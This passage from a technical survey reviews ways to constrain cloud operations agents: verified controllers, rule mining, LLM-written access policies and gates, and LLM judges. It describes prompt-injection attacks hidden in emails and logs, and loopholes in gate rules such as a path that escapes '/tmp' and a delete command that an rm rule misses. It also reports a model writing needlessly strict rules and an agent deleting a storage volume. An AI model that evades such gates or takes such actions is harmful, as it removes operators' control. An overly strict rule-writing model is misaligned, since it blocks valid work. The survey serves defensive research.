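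The property rules out many bugs without anyone having to foresee them. In one example, a controller creates a network service, then a configuration record, then the servers. If it crashes after the first step, it restarts, finds that the service exists and wrongly skips the configuration record every time. Sun and colleagues report that in 69% of the bugs found by earlier testing tools (70 bugs), the controller never reached the desired state. The property excludes all 70, but not all of the rest. It also does not ensure that the desired state is sensible. If an agent asks for one copy of checkout, a verified controller will reliably provide one, even if one is too few.

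Sun and colleagues also proved a rule for RabbitMQ, a messaging system that can lose data when it shrinks: the number of replicas must never decrease. At first they enforced it with a Kubernetes validation rule on the desired state, which is a gate of the kind described earlier. The attempted proof showed how the rule could fail. With invented numbers:

1. A user deletes a description that asked for five replicas. Kubernetes has not yet removed the old servers.
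2. The user creates a new description that asks for three. The gate allows it because no existing description has decreased.
3. The controller finds the five old servers and reduces them to three.

The fix makes the controller wait until Kubernetes has removed the old set. If the original version had caused an outage, it would have done so even though the rule was stated and checked, because the gate applied the rule correctly to the declared state while the real state violated it.

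Sun and colleagues then ran 993 functional tests on their three verified controllers and found one more bug. A misconfigured ZooKeeper could block its controller, because their description of how ZooKeeper behaves had left out misconfiguration.

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) checks how several controllers interact under a given configuration by exploring the possible orders of events in a simplified model of Kubernetes. The user chooses properties from four groups: where copies run, how many there are, whether they start and stop as expected, and whether the system enters an endless cycle.

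The researchers collected 16 real or potential failures that involved such interactions and modeled eight of them. Kivi found the violation in all eight and raised no false alarms on corrected versions. They also reproduced seven of the eight in a real cluster, leaving out one that involved a kernel crash.

In one of the eight, a user applied an updated file that left out the number of replicas, so Kubernetes used its default of one. The replica rule for checkout would catch this if the gate checked the file after Kubernetes had filled in the default. In another, a machine was taken out of service for maintenance, and its pods moved elsewhere and didn't move back, so later machine failures took out too many pods at once. The replica rule would have passed until those failures, but a rule about how evenly the pods are spread could have given a warning.

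The eight-out-of-eight result can't be read as a success rate for Kubernetes outages in general, because Liu, Lim and colleagues excluded failures from DNS, the Linux kernel, configuration syntax and credentials, and used the collected failures to help choose the properties. The model also omits customers' requests, the controllers' error handling and PodDisruptionBudgets. The version of checkout that rejects every payment would therefore pass, as would the empty address record at AWS. *Agar* (2026) adds that Kivi and Anvil both address correctness but not performance, so a service that gives the right answers too slowly could satisfy either.

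Finding a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone will repair it. By 2022, one of the testing tools behind Anvil's 69% figure had found 46 serious bugs in ten controllers, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022, *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers*). *Garen* (2026) examined 51 bugs that leave Kubernetes controllers with inconsistent information. Many remain unresolved, and developers often reject proposed fixes because they would slow the system or break compatibility with older software.

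## Mining rules from code, tests, configurations and past failures

Anvil and Kivi check properties that researchers chose by hand. *Specification mining* tries to infer such rules automatically from code, tests, configurations, execution records or past failures. If it worked well enough, companies could prevent outages in the unstated but expressible class without anyone thinking of the missing rule. For example, a program that compared the routes in Google's network could have found that all routes to an internal service had a length of three, but it would probably also have found many meaningless patterns.

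### Propose and discard

Daikon, a tool from MIT, established the basic method. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, showed that it could rediscover the known invariants of small textbook programs. According to Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, it records the values of a program's variables during test runs and then works in three steps:

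1. It fills in 75 templates, such as "$x$ is constant", "$a \le x \le b$" and "$x \le y$", with the program's variables, and assumes at first that every resulting candidate is true.
2. It checks each candidate against each recorded value and discards the candidate at the first contradiction.
3. For each survivor, it computes the probability that the pattern would appear by chance in random data, and reports the rule only if that probability is below a threshold.

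Suppose a miner like this reads 30 daily records of the checkout service. The first five are below, and on the other 25 days the number of copies is again three, four or five.

| Day | Copies | Nodes they run on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| `replicas == 3` | Discarded on day 3 |
| `replicas == nodes` | Discarded on day 4 |
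| `nodes <= replicas` | Survives, but is useless because one copy can't run on two nodes |
| `replicas >= 3` | Survives, and is the rule the team wants |
| `replicas <= 5` | Survives only because checkout had a quiet month |

The last two rules come from the same template and data. A gate that enforced both would stop an agent from cutting checkout to one copy, but would also stop it from adding copies before a sale.

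The chance test does not expose the accidental rule. If it treats every count from 1 to 10 as equally likely, thirty counts in a row of at least three have a probability of $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%, and thirty in a row of at most five have a probability of $0.5^{30}$, or about one in a billion. Both rules pass a 1% threshold, and the accidental "at most five" rule looks far more certain. The test guards against having too few records, but it can't detect that they all came from the same quiet month.

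Ernst and colleagues describe a case in which Daikon reported that a stack never holds an empty item. The program allows empty items, but the test run never added one. They consider the report valuable because it reveals a gap in the tests. That is reasonable when a programmer reads Daikon's output, but a gate would enforce the rule and reject empty items.

In experiments with small Java programs, a separate checking tool could prove over 95% of the properties Daikon reported. Inferring sound properties for large cloud systems has turned out to be much harder.

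### Comparing a bug with its repair

Oathkeeper, a tool that Lou and colleagues built after studying silent failures, infers rules from *regression tests*, which developers add after fixing a bug to check that it has not returned. It runs each test on the repaired and faulty versions of the program and records the sequence of events in each run. It uses 18 templates to infer rules from the repaired version's run, then keeps only those that the faulty version's run breaks.

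One template is "every $p$ is followed by a later $q$". Lou and colleagues illustrate it with two short sequences, to which the event names here are an invented addition. A program opens a session in ZooKeeper, ZooKeeper deletes the program's record when the session ends, and other programs read the list of records:

- Repaired version: open, delete, read, open, delete
- Faulty version: open, delete, read, open

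Three rules hold in the repaired run: every "open" is followed by a "delete", every "read" by an "open", and every "read" by a "delete". The faulty run also satisfies "read, then open", so Oathkeeper drops that rule and keeps the two that the faulty run breaks. "Open, then delete" is the guarantee that the bug violated, while "read, then delete" is an accident, since reading a list doesn't cause a deletion. To remove such accidents, Oathkeeper checks the remaining rules against runs of all the system's other tests. A single test that reads the list without a later deletion eliminates the accidental rule, if such a test exists.

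Oathkeeper extracted 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka. The researchers then reproduced seven failures that had appeared 9 to 34 months after the old ones. The rules caught six, in under a second on average, and checking them slowed the systems by 1.27%. They missed the seventh, in which a program that reconnected to ZooKeeper was notified that a record had been created when it should have been notified that the record had changed. One of Oathkeeper's templates could express the broken guarantee, but the old test wasn't good enough for Oathkeeper to infer the right rule from it.

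Seven is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for six out of seven runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. The sample is also favorable, because the researchers chose later failures that broke guarantees related to the old ones.

Some accidental rules survived the filters. In a trial on working systems, 66% of the 1,209 rules for HDFS were activated, and 9% of those, about 70 rules, raised false alarms. Only 11% of ZooKeeper's rules were activated, so the trial did not test the other 89%.

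Oathkeeper learns from code and tests, but no published tool seems to mine rules from postmortems. Tran and colleagues built their collection of incident reports for predicting causes and repairs, and *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) is about extracting facts. A tool that turned those facts into rules would still need something to test the rules against. Oathkeeper has a faulty program and a repaired one, but a public postmortem normally comes with neither.

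### Turning tests into checkers

Most tests have nothing to do with past bugs, and they contain knowledge too. A test usually ends with an *assertion*, a line that gives the expected result. T2C, which Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, turns assertions into checks that run alongside the live system. One ZooKeeper test creates a temporary record called `/stest`, disconnects, waits, and asserts that the record has gone. T2C processes a test like this in several steps:

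1. It works backward from the assertion and collects the lines needed to evaluate it. It leaves out lines that change the system, because a checker should only observe.
2. It runs the test and records which operations came before the assertion. These become the condition for running the check.
3. It replaces specific values with placeholders, using the same placeholder wherever two values are equal. `/stest` becomes "any record".
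4. It tries small variations in the condition, such as repeating an operation or swapping the order of two.
5. It runs each checker during other tests that the system passes, and discards any checker that raises an alarm.

The resulting checker applies to every temporary record: once the session that created it has closed, the record must be gone.

ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase have 12,302 tests between them, but only 2,172 suited the method. T2C built 1,933 complete checkers and discarded about two thirds of them in validation, leaving 672. Step 3 can make a checker apply in too few situations, because if a test happens to use the same name for two unrelated things, T2C assumes that they must always be equal.

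To test the checkers, the researchers searched the four systems' issue trackers for words such as "silent" and "corrupt". They drew a random sample from the results and reproduced 20 silent failures, spending about a week on each. T2C caught 15 of them. On average, developers had written the tests behind the useful checkers 3.9 years before the failures. The researchers excluded any test that could reproduce one of the 20 failures.

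They also tried older methods on the same 20 failures. Oathkeeper's method caught five, and Daikon-style rules about variables caught three. Five out of 20 is probably a better guide to how Oathkeeper would perform on new failures than its earlier result of six out of seven. Lou and Huang worked on both tools, so the lower result is unlikely to be due to a choice of test cases that put Oathkeeper at a disadvantage.

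An HDFS bug shows why T2C did better. A snapshot of a file is supposed to never change, but the bug caused snapshots to include text that users added later. The sequence of events was the same with and without the bug, so no rule about the order of events could detect it. T2C detected it by comparing the snapshot's length with the original length.

However, the methods miss different failures. Oathkeeper's method caught three that T2C missed, so the two together caught 18 of the 20. T2C missed failures because tests were absent, lacked useful assertions, or were too tangled to generalize. In one failure it missed, HBase never applied a change to a table. After the researchers added a short test of that operation, T2C produced a checker that caught the failure.

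*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out what the values in a test mean, because a tool that looks only for equal values can misread them. For example, if a test adds the number 1 to an empty list and asserts that the list's length is 1, such a tool may conclude that the length always equals the number added, and expect a length of 5 after somebody adds a 5. FlyCatcher's checkers also keep their own running record of what the state should be. From 400 tests it produced 334 checkers, of which 300 passed other tests that it had not used. That is 2.6 times as many correct checkers as T2C produced, and they caught 5.2 times as many errors. The researchers had inserted these errors themselves, so the result doesn't show how many real failures FlyCatcher would catch. The checkers also slowed the systems by 2.7% to 40.3%, which may be too much for some services.

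### Testing rules by deployment

Cloud configurations are another source of rules. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes Zodiac, a tool that mines rules from public Terraform files for Microsoft Azure. A typical rule is that a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. Terraform accepts a file that breaks this rule, and the error appears only when Azure tries to build the system.

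Zodiac begins much as Daikon does, by filling in 84 templates with patterns from about 6,000 projects. A pattern has the form "if $X$, then $Y$", and Zodiac calculates two numbers for it:

$$\text{confidence} = P(Y \mid X), \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y)}$$

Confidence is low if many projects break the pattern. Lift is close to 1 if $X$ makes no difference. For example, if 98% of machines have a backup label, "machines in Europe have a backup label" probably has high confidence, but its lift is about 1 because machines elsewhere have the label too.

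These two filters removed about 5,600 of the 9,800 candidates. A language model then supplied limits that rarely appear in the projects, such as the maximum number of network cards for each type of machine.

Next, for each remaining candidate, Zodiac takes a real configuration that obeys the rule and cuts it down to the parts that matter. It then makes the smallest change that breaks this rule and, as far as possible, no other. Finally, it deploys both versions on Azure. If the original works and the altered version fails, Zodiac accepts the rule.

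Zodiac's process produced 539 rules, and 29 of them (5.4%) were still false. Zodiac found 17 of the false ones automatically by looking for real projects that broke the rule but deployed anyway. The researchers found the other 12 only by comparing every rule with the documentation and testing the doubtful ones. One false rule required every virtual machine on a private network to name a source image, the template for its disk. A machine can also start from an existing disk, but hardly any project in the collection did so. When Zodiac altered a configuration to break this rule, the deployment failed for a different reason, which Zodiac's checks didn't account for.

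The 510 remaining rules exposed errors in 85 projects, about 2% of those checked, and in four official usage examples. Some of these errors are hard to repair. For example, if two networks have overlapping address ranges, Azure builds both and then rejects the connection between them. The user may have to delete the networks and everything in them and start again.

Zodiac checks candidate rules by deploying to Azure, which is a reliable test but limits it to rules whose violation makes a deployment fail. Azure will deploy a single copy of checkout, or a database open to the internet, without an error, so Zodiac would discard both "at least three copies" and the ban on public exposure as false. It would miss most of a company's own safety rules for the same reason, since they mostly concern things that Azure would deploy.

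### Mining a network's configuration

In *Config2Spec*, Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2020) mine rules from a single network's configuration. They observe that operators are reluctant to write a specification and often do not know what it would contain. Config2Spec looks for four kinds of policy: traffic from a router can reach a destination, cannot reach it, passes through a particular router on the way, or spreads over at least two paths.

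The user also chooses how many links may fail at once. Config2Spec starts with all possible policies, simulates the network with various links down, and discards each policy that does not hold. When few false policies are left, a verification tool checks the remaining policies against every permitted combination of failures. The result contains all the policies of these four kinds that hold, and no others. For networks with more than 150 routers, Config2Spec took up to 2.7 or 13.7 hours, depending on the routing system.

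"Exact" here means exact for the given configuration and number of failures. In Birkner and colleagues' example network, a filter on one link blocks traffic from router 5 to a destination. The policy "router 5 cannot reach this destination" holds while every link works, but if that link fails, the traffic takes another path and arrives. Config2Spec therefore reports the policy if the user allows for no failures and omits it if the user allows for one. If the block was a security measure, the omission is a useful warning, but only if an operator notices it.

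The configuration may also be wrong. One operator told the researchers that engineers often forget their short-term fixes, which stay in place long after the engineers have left the company. Config2Spec can't distinguish a forgotten fix from a deliberate policy, so if a gate enforced its output, an agent that tried to remove the fix would violate the specification.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | Tested on | Missed failures | False rules or alarms | Human work |
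|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daikon-style rules | 20 silent failures | 17 | 4.7–22.8% of checks | Choosing varied test runs |
| Oathkeeper | 7 related failures, then 20 others | 1, then 15 | 4–12% of active rules, then 3.9–17.9% of checks | Collecting old bugs with their repairs and tests |
| T2C | The same 20 failures | 5 | 0.6–3.2% of checks | About a week of setup for HBase, then reviewing noisy checkers |
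| FlyCatcher | 400 tests, with artificial errors | No count for real failures | 10% of checkers | Supplying existing tests |
| Zodiac | About 4,200 cloud projects | Unknown | 5.4% of accepted rules | Preparing templates and reviewing all 539 rules |
| Config2Spec | Networks, some with over 150 routers | None of its four kinds of policy | None for the given configuration | Deciding whether the configuration is right |

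The false-alarm figures are hard to compare because some count rules and others count individual checks. One bad rule that runs constantly can produce most of the alarms. During half an hour of random work and network faults, T2C raised 403 false alarms in ZooKeeper, nearly all from checkers based on two tests. An engineer could switch those checkers off quickly, but the Daikon-style method produced 116,852 rules for the four systems, too many for anyone to review. One rule required a certain sampling rate to always equal 0.1, which was just the setting in the test environment. Another required the size of a cache never to equal the interval for closing idle connections, an unrelated quantity.

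Only Zodiac and Config2Spec produce rules that a gate could readily use, because those rules can be checked against a proposed configuration before it takes effect. Oathkeeper, T2C and FlyCatcher check software as it runs, so they report a violation only once it is happening. T2C took a median of 0.188 seconds to detect one, which is fast enough to limit the damage from many failures but not to prevent a deletion. All three tools' checkers could still help an operations agent as part of a no-regression condition, since they measure aspects of health that error rates miss.

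None of these experiments tested mined rules as a gate on an agent's actions. False rules would do more harm in a gate than in T2C, which only alerts an engineer. The engineer can ignore a bad alert, but a gate with the same rule could block a repair.

### Accidents and states that never occurred

These tools learn from what people have already run, tested or configured, so whether they can tell a real rule from an accident depends on what happened to be in the records. Before November 2025, Cloudflare's file for recognizing bots contained about 60 features. A miner would probably have proposed an upper limit near that number, which would have stopped the oversized file that caused the outage. The same template produces `replicas <= 5` for checkout. Nothing in either set of records shows that the first limit is useful and the second harmful.

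More data removes some rules that held only by coincidence, as a record of one busy sale would eliminate `replicas <= 5`. But rare situations stay rare even in a large collection, as the virtual machines without a source image show. Deliberate experiments, like Zodiac's deployments, work better where they are possible. An engineer can try nine copies of checkout in a test environment, but can't safely test in production whether deleting the only backup is harmful.

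Records also contain no examples of states the system has never been in. AWS had not fully restarted two of S3's subsystems in its larger regions for many years before the 2017 outage, so recent records could not have included an example of a safe restart at that scale. A rule miner given only records from healthy weeks might likewise classify an operations agent's correct repair as a violation because nobody had needed that repair before.

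Mined rules can also have the general limits of invariants. *Specula* (2026) generates formal specifications for system code and searches them for violations. It found 249 bugs in 48 projects, 207 of them new, so automatically generated rules can reveal problems developers overlooked. But 99.1% of its invariants are safety properties, so very few could require a service to recover eventually.

Rules learned from one bug have caught later bugs with different causes, which is the best evidence that miners do more than memorize the past. Oathkeeper's rules did this in six of its seven cases because they described the broken guarantee rather than the faulty line of code. T2C's results support the same conclusion, since the useful tests were years older than the failures.

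The "different causes" can still be fairly similar. In ZooKeeper, for example, a bug let in a new record while a session was closing. The developers fixed one path to this error but missed another, which caused one of the six later failures that Oathkeeper caught. Catching it is useful, but it is weaker evidence that mining can find a guarantee that nobody has ever tested or seen broken. For the HBase failure that T2C missed, the researchers first had to write the test themselves, and by then they knew what had gone wrong.

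## Having AI models draft or check the rules

A language model might have suggested the test that T2C lacked for the HBase failure, because models are trained on many manuals, programs and postmortems, which cover failures that one system's records don't contain. Researchers have proposed using models to translate a person's policy into a form that a program can check, to propose rules that nobody has written, to write a narrow policy for each task before the agent acts, and to judge each action without fixed rules.

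AI models could help prevent outages by translating written rules that nobody checks into checkable invariants, and by proposing invariants that could be expressed but that nobody has written. Policies for single tasks try to avoid the need for a complete list of hazards. A model acting as a judge might even catch some outages that no rule can express, though it offers no guarantee.

### Translating a policy into code

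Many safety policies exist only as sentences on a wiki, where no gate can check them. Gates often use Rego, the language of a widely used policy checker called Open Policy Agent. Suppose the wiki says, "On-call engineers may restart checkout, except during a sale." A model might translate this as:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "restart"
    input.service == "checkout"
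    input.user.role == "on-call"
}
```

The code compiles and gives the right answer on ordinary days. But the model left out the exception, so an agent working for an on-call engineer could restart checkout during a sale.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe dropped conditions as a common error in LLM-generated policies. They had Claude translate 372 written access policies into Rego, first with a single prompt and then with a pipeline that extracts who may do what under which conditions, writes the code, and repairs it using a compiler, a style checker and tests. The pipeline's code passed every check for 50.3% of the policies, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt.

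The difference arose mostly because the single prompt often returned no code. On the 77 policies for which both methods produced code, 90.9% of the pipeline's results passed, against 74.0% for the single prompt. The pipeline rejected 166 policies as too unclear to translate. This is a fairly safe failure, because an engineer then knows the rule is missing.

Silent errors are more dangerous. The single prompt correctly translated only three of eight bans, while the pipeline managed seven. A typical faulty ban had the line `default allow := false` but no rule that explicitly denied the action. Such a ban has no effect if another team's rule allows the action. The pipeline's tests can also miss errors, because the pipeline derives both the tests and the code from the same extracted conditions. Two extra checks compare the code with the original sentence, but they look only for conditions about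 ownership and status. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy leave conditions about time, such as "during a sale", to future work.

People make mistakes in Rego too. *RegoMender* (2026) draws on repairs to Rego policies from 2,847 code repositories, and notes that a policy can return "undefined" if some data is missing. Some gates may treat that result as permission. A translated rule is also limited to the data that the gate receives. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a classical access policy checks facts about the user, the device and the resource but has no field for the action. A gate for an operations agent needs one, because restarting a database and deleting it are very different requests.

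An older experiment shows that models also err by being too strict. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote rules from plain-language requirements:

| Agent | Rules | Result on risky cases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 25 | Stopped 87.26% |
| Controls a robot | 10 | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
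| Drives a car | 6 | Prevented 5 of 8 violations |

Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful actions that the rules blocked. The robot's figures are hard to interpret because *AgentSpec* also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is what recall normally means.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the errors are instructive. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples and left similar ones exposed. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for a houseplant. In the driving tests, its collision rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five meters, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance. The hand-written rules also made mistakes in the code tests, where they flagged 333 programs and the researchers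 judged 58 of them (17%) harmless on inspection.

### Proposing rules that nobody has written

A model can also read about an incident and suggest what would have prevented it. Given AWS's account of the S3 outage of 2017, in which a mistyped command removed too many servers, a model might propose any of these:

- "The billing playbook may remove at most five servers." This would have limited the damage in 2017, but it does nothing about the same mistake in another tool.
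- "No command may endanger availability." No program can check this without a definition of "endanger".
- "No removal may take a subsystem below its minimum capacity." AWS adopted this rule after the outage.

*AIR* (2026) reports that models still make the first two kinds of mistake. GPT-5 wrote rules for responding to incidents from a description of an agent, three sample rules and examples of risky tasks, and nobody corrected the rules before they were tested. They worked well overall for agents that run code, control robots or operate computers, but some fitted one example too closely and others were too abstract. *AIR* concludes that people need to check and correct such rules.

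Another approach starts with experts' rules and improves them using past runs that somebody has labeled safe or unsafe. *AutoSpec* (2026) does this in a loop:

1. It applies the current rules to the labeled runs.
2. It collects safe runs that the rules flagged and unsafe runs that they missed.
3. It generates edits that would correct these errors.
4. It tests the edits and keeps the best revision.

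A rule that blocks every command containing `rm -rf /` also blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a routine clean-up, and misses `find / -delete`, which erases files just as thoroughly. If an agent had tried both commands, both errors would appear in the labeled runs, and the loop could correct them. But the loop can't learn from a kind of harm that no agent has caused, and mining tools that don't use language models have the same limit.

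None of these experiments had a model write rules from one year's postmortems and then tested those rules against the next year's outages. That would be the most direct way to find out how many of the missing rules a model can supply.

### A policy for each task

The same action can be necessary in one task and disastrous in another. Yang and colleagues mention that on Azure, changing a virtual machine from the "standard" type to "spot" requires destroying it and creating it again. (Spot machines are cheaper, but the provider can reclaim them.) A general ban on deletion would block this change. A policy written only for the task "move `reports-1` to spot" could allow four steps and nothing else:

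1. Read the configuration of `reports-1`.
2. Save an image of its disk.
3. Delete `reports-1`, but only after the image exists.
4. Create a spot machine from that image.

The policy doesn't have to mention other machines, because it forbids everything it doesn't allow. It would have blocked the PocketOS deletion if the gate had checked the agent's direct request to Railway, since repairing credentials in a test environment doesn't require deleting a storage volume.

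An engineer would have to write policies of this kind by hand for every task. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes that developers or models write policies in advance for different user intents, but somebody has to anticipate those intents. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a model write the policy when the user makes a request. The model reads only the request, the tools' documentation and other information that the developer trusts, so a malicious email can't influence the policy. An ordinary program then enforces it.

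In their small study of 20 office and file tasks, with a 2024 model, an agent completed 12.0 tasks on average under these policies and 14.0 without any. A fixed policy that blocked every change completed none. One of their sample constraints allows deletion only in the folder for temporary files:

```
rm "/tmp/.*"
```

The pattern also matches `/tmp/../var/lib/orders`, which is outside `/tmp` and could hold a database. A gate would have to resolve the path before checking it.

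A policy written before the task starts can turn out to be too narrow. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model revise the policy as the agent learns more, and a separate program check each revision. Let $A(P)$ be the set of actions that policy $P$ permits. A revision $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Somebody has to approve a model's revision to the policy if it would allow anything the current policy forbids. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, checks for this. If the policy allows the agent to run three to five copies of the checkout service, a revision to "four or five" passes. A revision to "two to five" needs approval because it would also allow two copies. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if malicious text has manipulated the model that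 writes the revisions.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without the policies and 1.0% with them, even though the researchers had every revision approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policies and the expansions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval.

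*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool's output may lead to looser constraints. The solver guards against this only if the approver is careful. Shi and colleagues also call shrinking permissions safe because it only removes options, but during an outage one of the removed options may be the repair.

### What still gets through

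Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, ran the most informative recent test. They used 2026 models and policies like the one for `reports-1`, in which earlier steps determine what the agent may do next. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then looked for any permitted sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. This tests the policy separately from the agent's own resistance to attack. The results are also relevant to accidents, since it doesn't matter why the agent takes a harmful step.

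The policies blocked 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks, they blocked 137 of 212 attacks (65%), twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools did. Of the 75 attacks they didn't block, 12 succeeded because the model had written a looser policy than it could have. For example, some policies let the agent use a whole folder when the task needed only one file in it.

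The other 63 depended mostly on the meaning of what the agent wrote. In one, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback and the attacker changes a rejection into a recommendation to hire. In either case, the permitted agent writes to the permitted file. In terms of the four classes, about 6% of all the attacks resemble outages that are unstated but expressible, and about 30% resemble outages that are not expressible. A perfect policy writer would therefore have stopped only about another 6% of the attacks. The split might differ for outages, because the researchers chose attacks that used the same tools as the tasks.

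The policies only slightly reduced how often the agent completed its tasks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, its success rate with a policy was within 4% of its rate without one. When valid work failed, it was usually because the policy writer had no access to the live environment and made a wrong assumption about it. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". An operations policy could similarly allow repairs only to `checkout` in a cluster where the service is called `checkout-v2`. Writing a policy took 148 seconds on average for the longer tasks, which matters in an outage, though Samaddar's agent spent more than twice as long waiting for a person.

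Incidents are harder for this approach than office tasks, because a request like "find out why checkout is failing and fix it" doesn't specify which changes the repair will need. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider this a fundamental limit, because the policy writer can't predict actions that depend on data it hasn't read. Tiffany and colleagues let the writer leave part of the policy blank and fill it in after the agent has read a particular source. In an outage, that source would often be a log file, which can contain text from attackers. Having a person approve the repair after the diagnosis is safer, so operations agents would probably need approval more often than in the office tests, where 6% of revisions needed it.

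### Judging actions without fixed rules

A list of rules is limited by the events it describes. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) give the example of a rule that lets an agent reply to an email from a company unless the address doesn't accept replies. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has obeyed the rule, because the rule doesn't cover leaks. They suggest forbidding everything the rules don't explicitly allow.

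A second model could instead judge the action as a whole. Suppose an operations agent proposes to change the address that checkout uses for payments. The new address has the right format, so it passes the gate. By reading the configuration, the second model might detect that the address belongs to the payment company's test system, where no real purchase can succeed, even if nobody has written a rule about test addresses. But if an outdated comment in the file describes that address as the live system, the comment may mislead the model.

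Tiffany and colleagues use a judge only for narrow yes-or-no questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Their judge sometimes read the user's request too literally and blocked valid work. For example, it blocked an update to a rent payment because the user had called the payment a standing order and the bank had recorded it as a single payment. Tiffany and colleagues don't count the judge's contribution in their figures for blocked attacks, because they assume an attacker can fool it every time.

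Barke and Murali add that even a formal rule can depend on a judge if it contains a term that only a model can evaluate. For example, if a model decides what counts as busy, the rule "Do not deploy during a busy period" is no more certain than the model's answer.

### Why missing strength is harder to notice

Software testers face a similar problem. Developers increasingly ask language models to write *test oracles*, the parts of tests that decide whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of this practice. Of these, 38 reported weak or missing assertions, which let faulty behavior pass, while only 11 reported assertions so strict that they rejected correct behavior.

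Mughal and Bilal's running example is a program that identifies leap years. The assertion "every leap year is divisible by 4" is true, but a program that wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year would still satisfy it. A model-written gate rule can be weak in the same way. The rule "checkout must have at least one copy" is sensible, but it allows too few copies if the service needs three.

The 38 and 11 are counts of studies that mention a problem, so they don't show how often models make each kind of error. Part of the gap probably arises because researchers often run the new assertions on software that they believe is correct and discard any that fail. This removes strict assertions but keeps those that never fail. Gates would probably develop the same bias in use, because engineers correct a rule when it blocks a valid repair but don't notice a weak rule until there is an outage it should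 have prevented.

A model can therefore make a list much longer without making it much more complete. If it writes 200 rules and none of them interferes with normal work, the rules may be excellent, or they may hardly restrict anything. The number of rules doesn't show which is true. Researchers can find out by deliberately adding faults and seeing whether the rules catch them, but only 13 of the 83 studies used this method to check the oracles.

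Mughal and Bilal also recommend asking what one could cite to defend an oracle's verdict. In just over half of the studies, the oracle needed no written specification, and some relied only on the model's own knowledge. It would help to list a source with each rule proposed for a gate. "Keep backups for 30 days" deserves more trust if it comes from a signed contract than if it comes from the model's estimate of what is typical.

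### Guaranteed safe AI

In alignment research, AI-written rules are part of a larger proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that testing alone can't give enough confidence in very capable systems. It proposes combining a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system satisfies the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a research area.

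The proposal ranks specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want in every context. The levels reflect how much safety a specification would provide if it worked. Several correspond roughly to approaches for operations agents:

| Level | Specification | Example in operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Natural language that an AI interprets | A model judges each action |
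| 3 | Hand-written, for limited properties | The replica rule |
| 4 | Formal logic with some learned concepts | A rule about "busy" periods |
| 5 | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Model-drafted rules after review |
| 6 | Hand-written and comprehensive | A complete list of rules for the gate |

Most gates are at level 3. The proposal ranks human-audited, AI-written rules above that level but below a comprehensive hand-written specification, which would take a lot of effort.

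The guarantee also depends on the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong is at most $\epsilon$ per step, a system proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

Someone must still judge whether the specification is right, and this may be the strongest objection to the proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that concepts such as harm are vague, and that a measurable substitute may fail once an AI optimizes for it. It replies that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of specification, and that AI can help people write one. An AI system could suggest specifications, criticize them, or find cases where two candidates give different answers.

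Finding cases where candidate rules disagree could be particularly useful. Suppose one rule requires three *declared* copies of checkout and another requires three *running* copies. A model could describe a service with three declared copies and only one running. An engineer can see from this example that the first rule accepts a service in trouble, which is much easier than comparing two formulas. But both rules accept a version of checkout that rejects every payment, so comparing them would not reveal that gap.

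Some questions also depend on priorities. A model can describe the risks of a quick repair like Samaddar's, but the company has to decide how much database exposure it would accept to end an outage sooner. For AI with wider effects, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that society should set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

### When an agent writes its own limits

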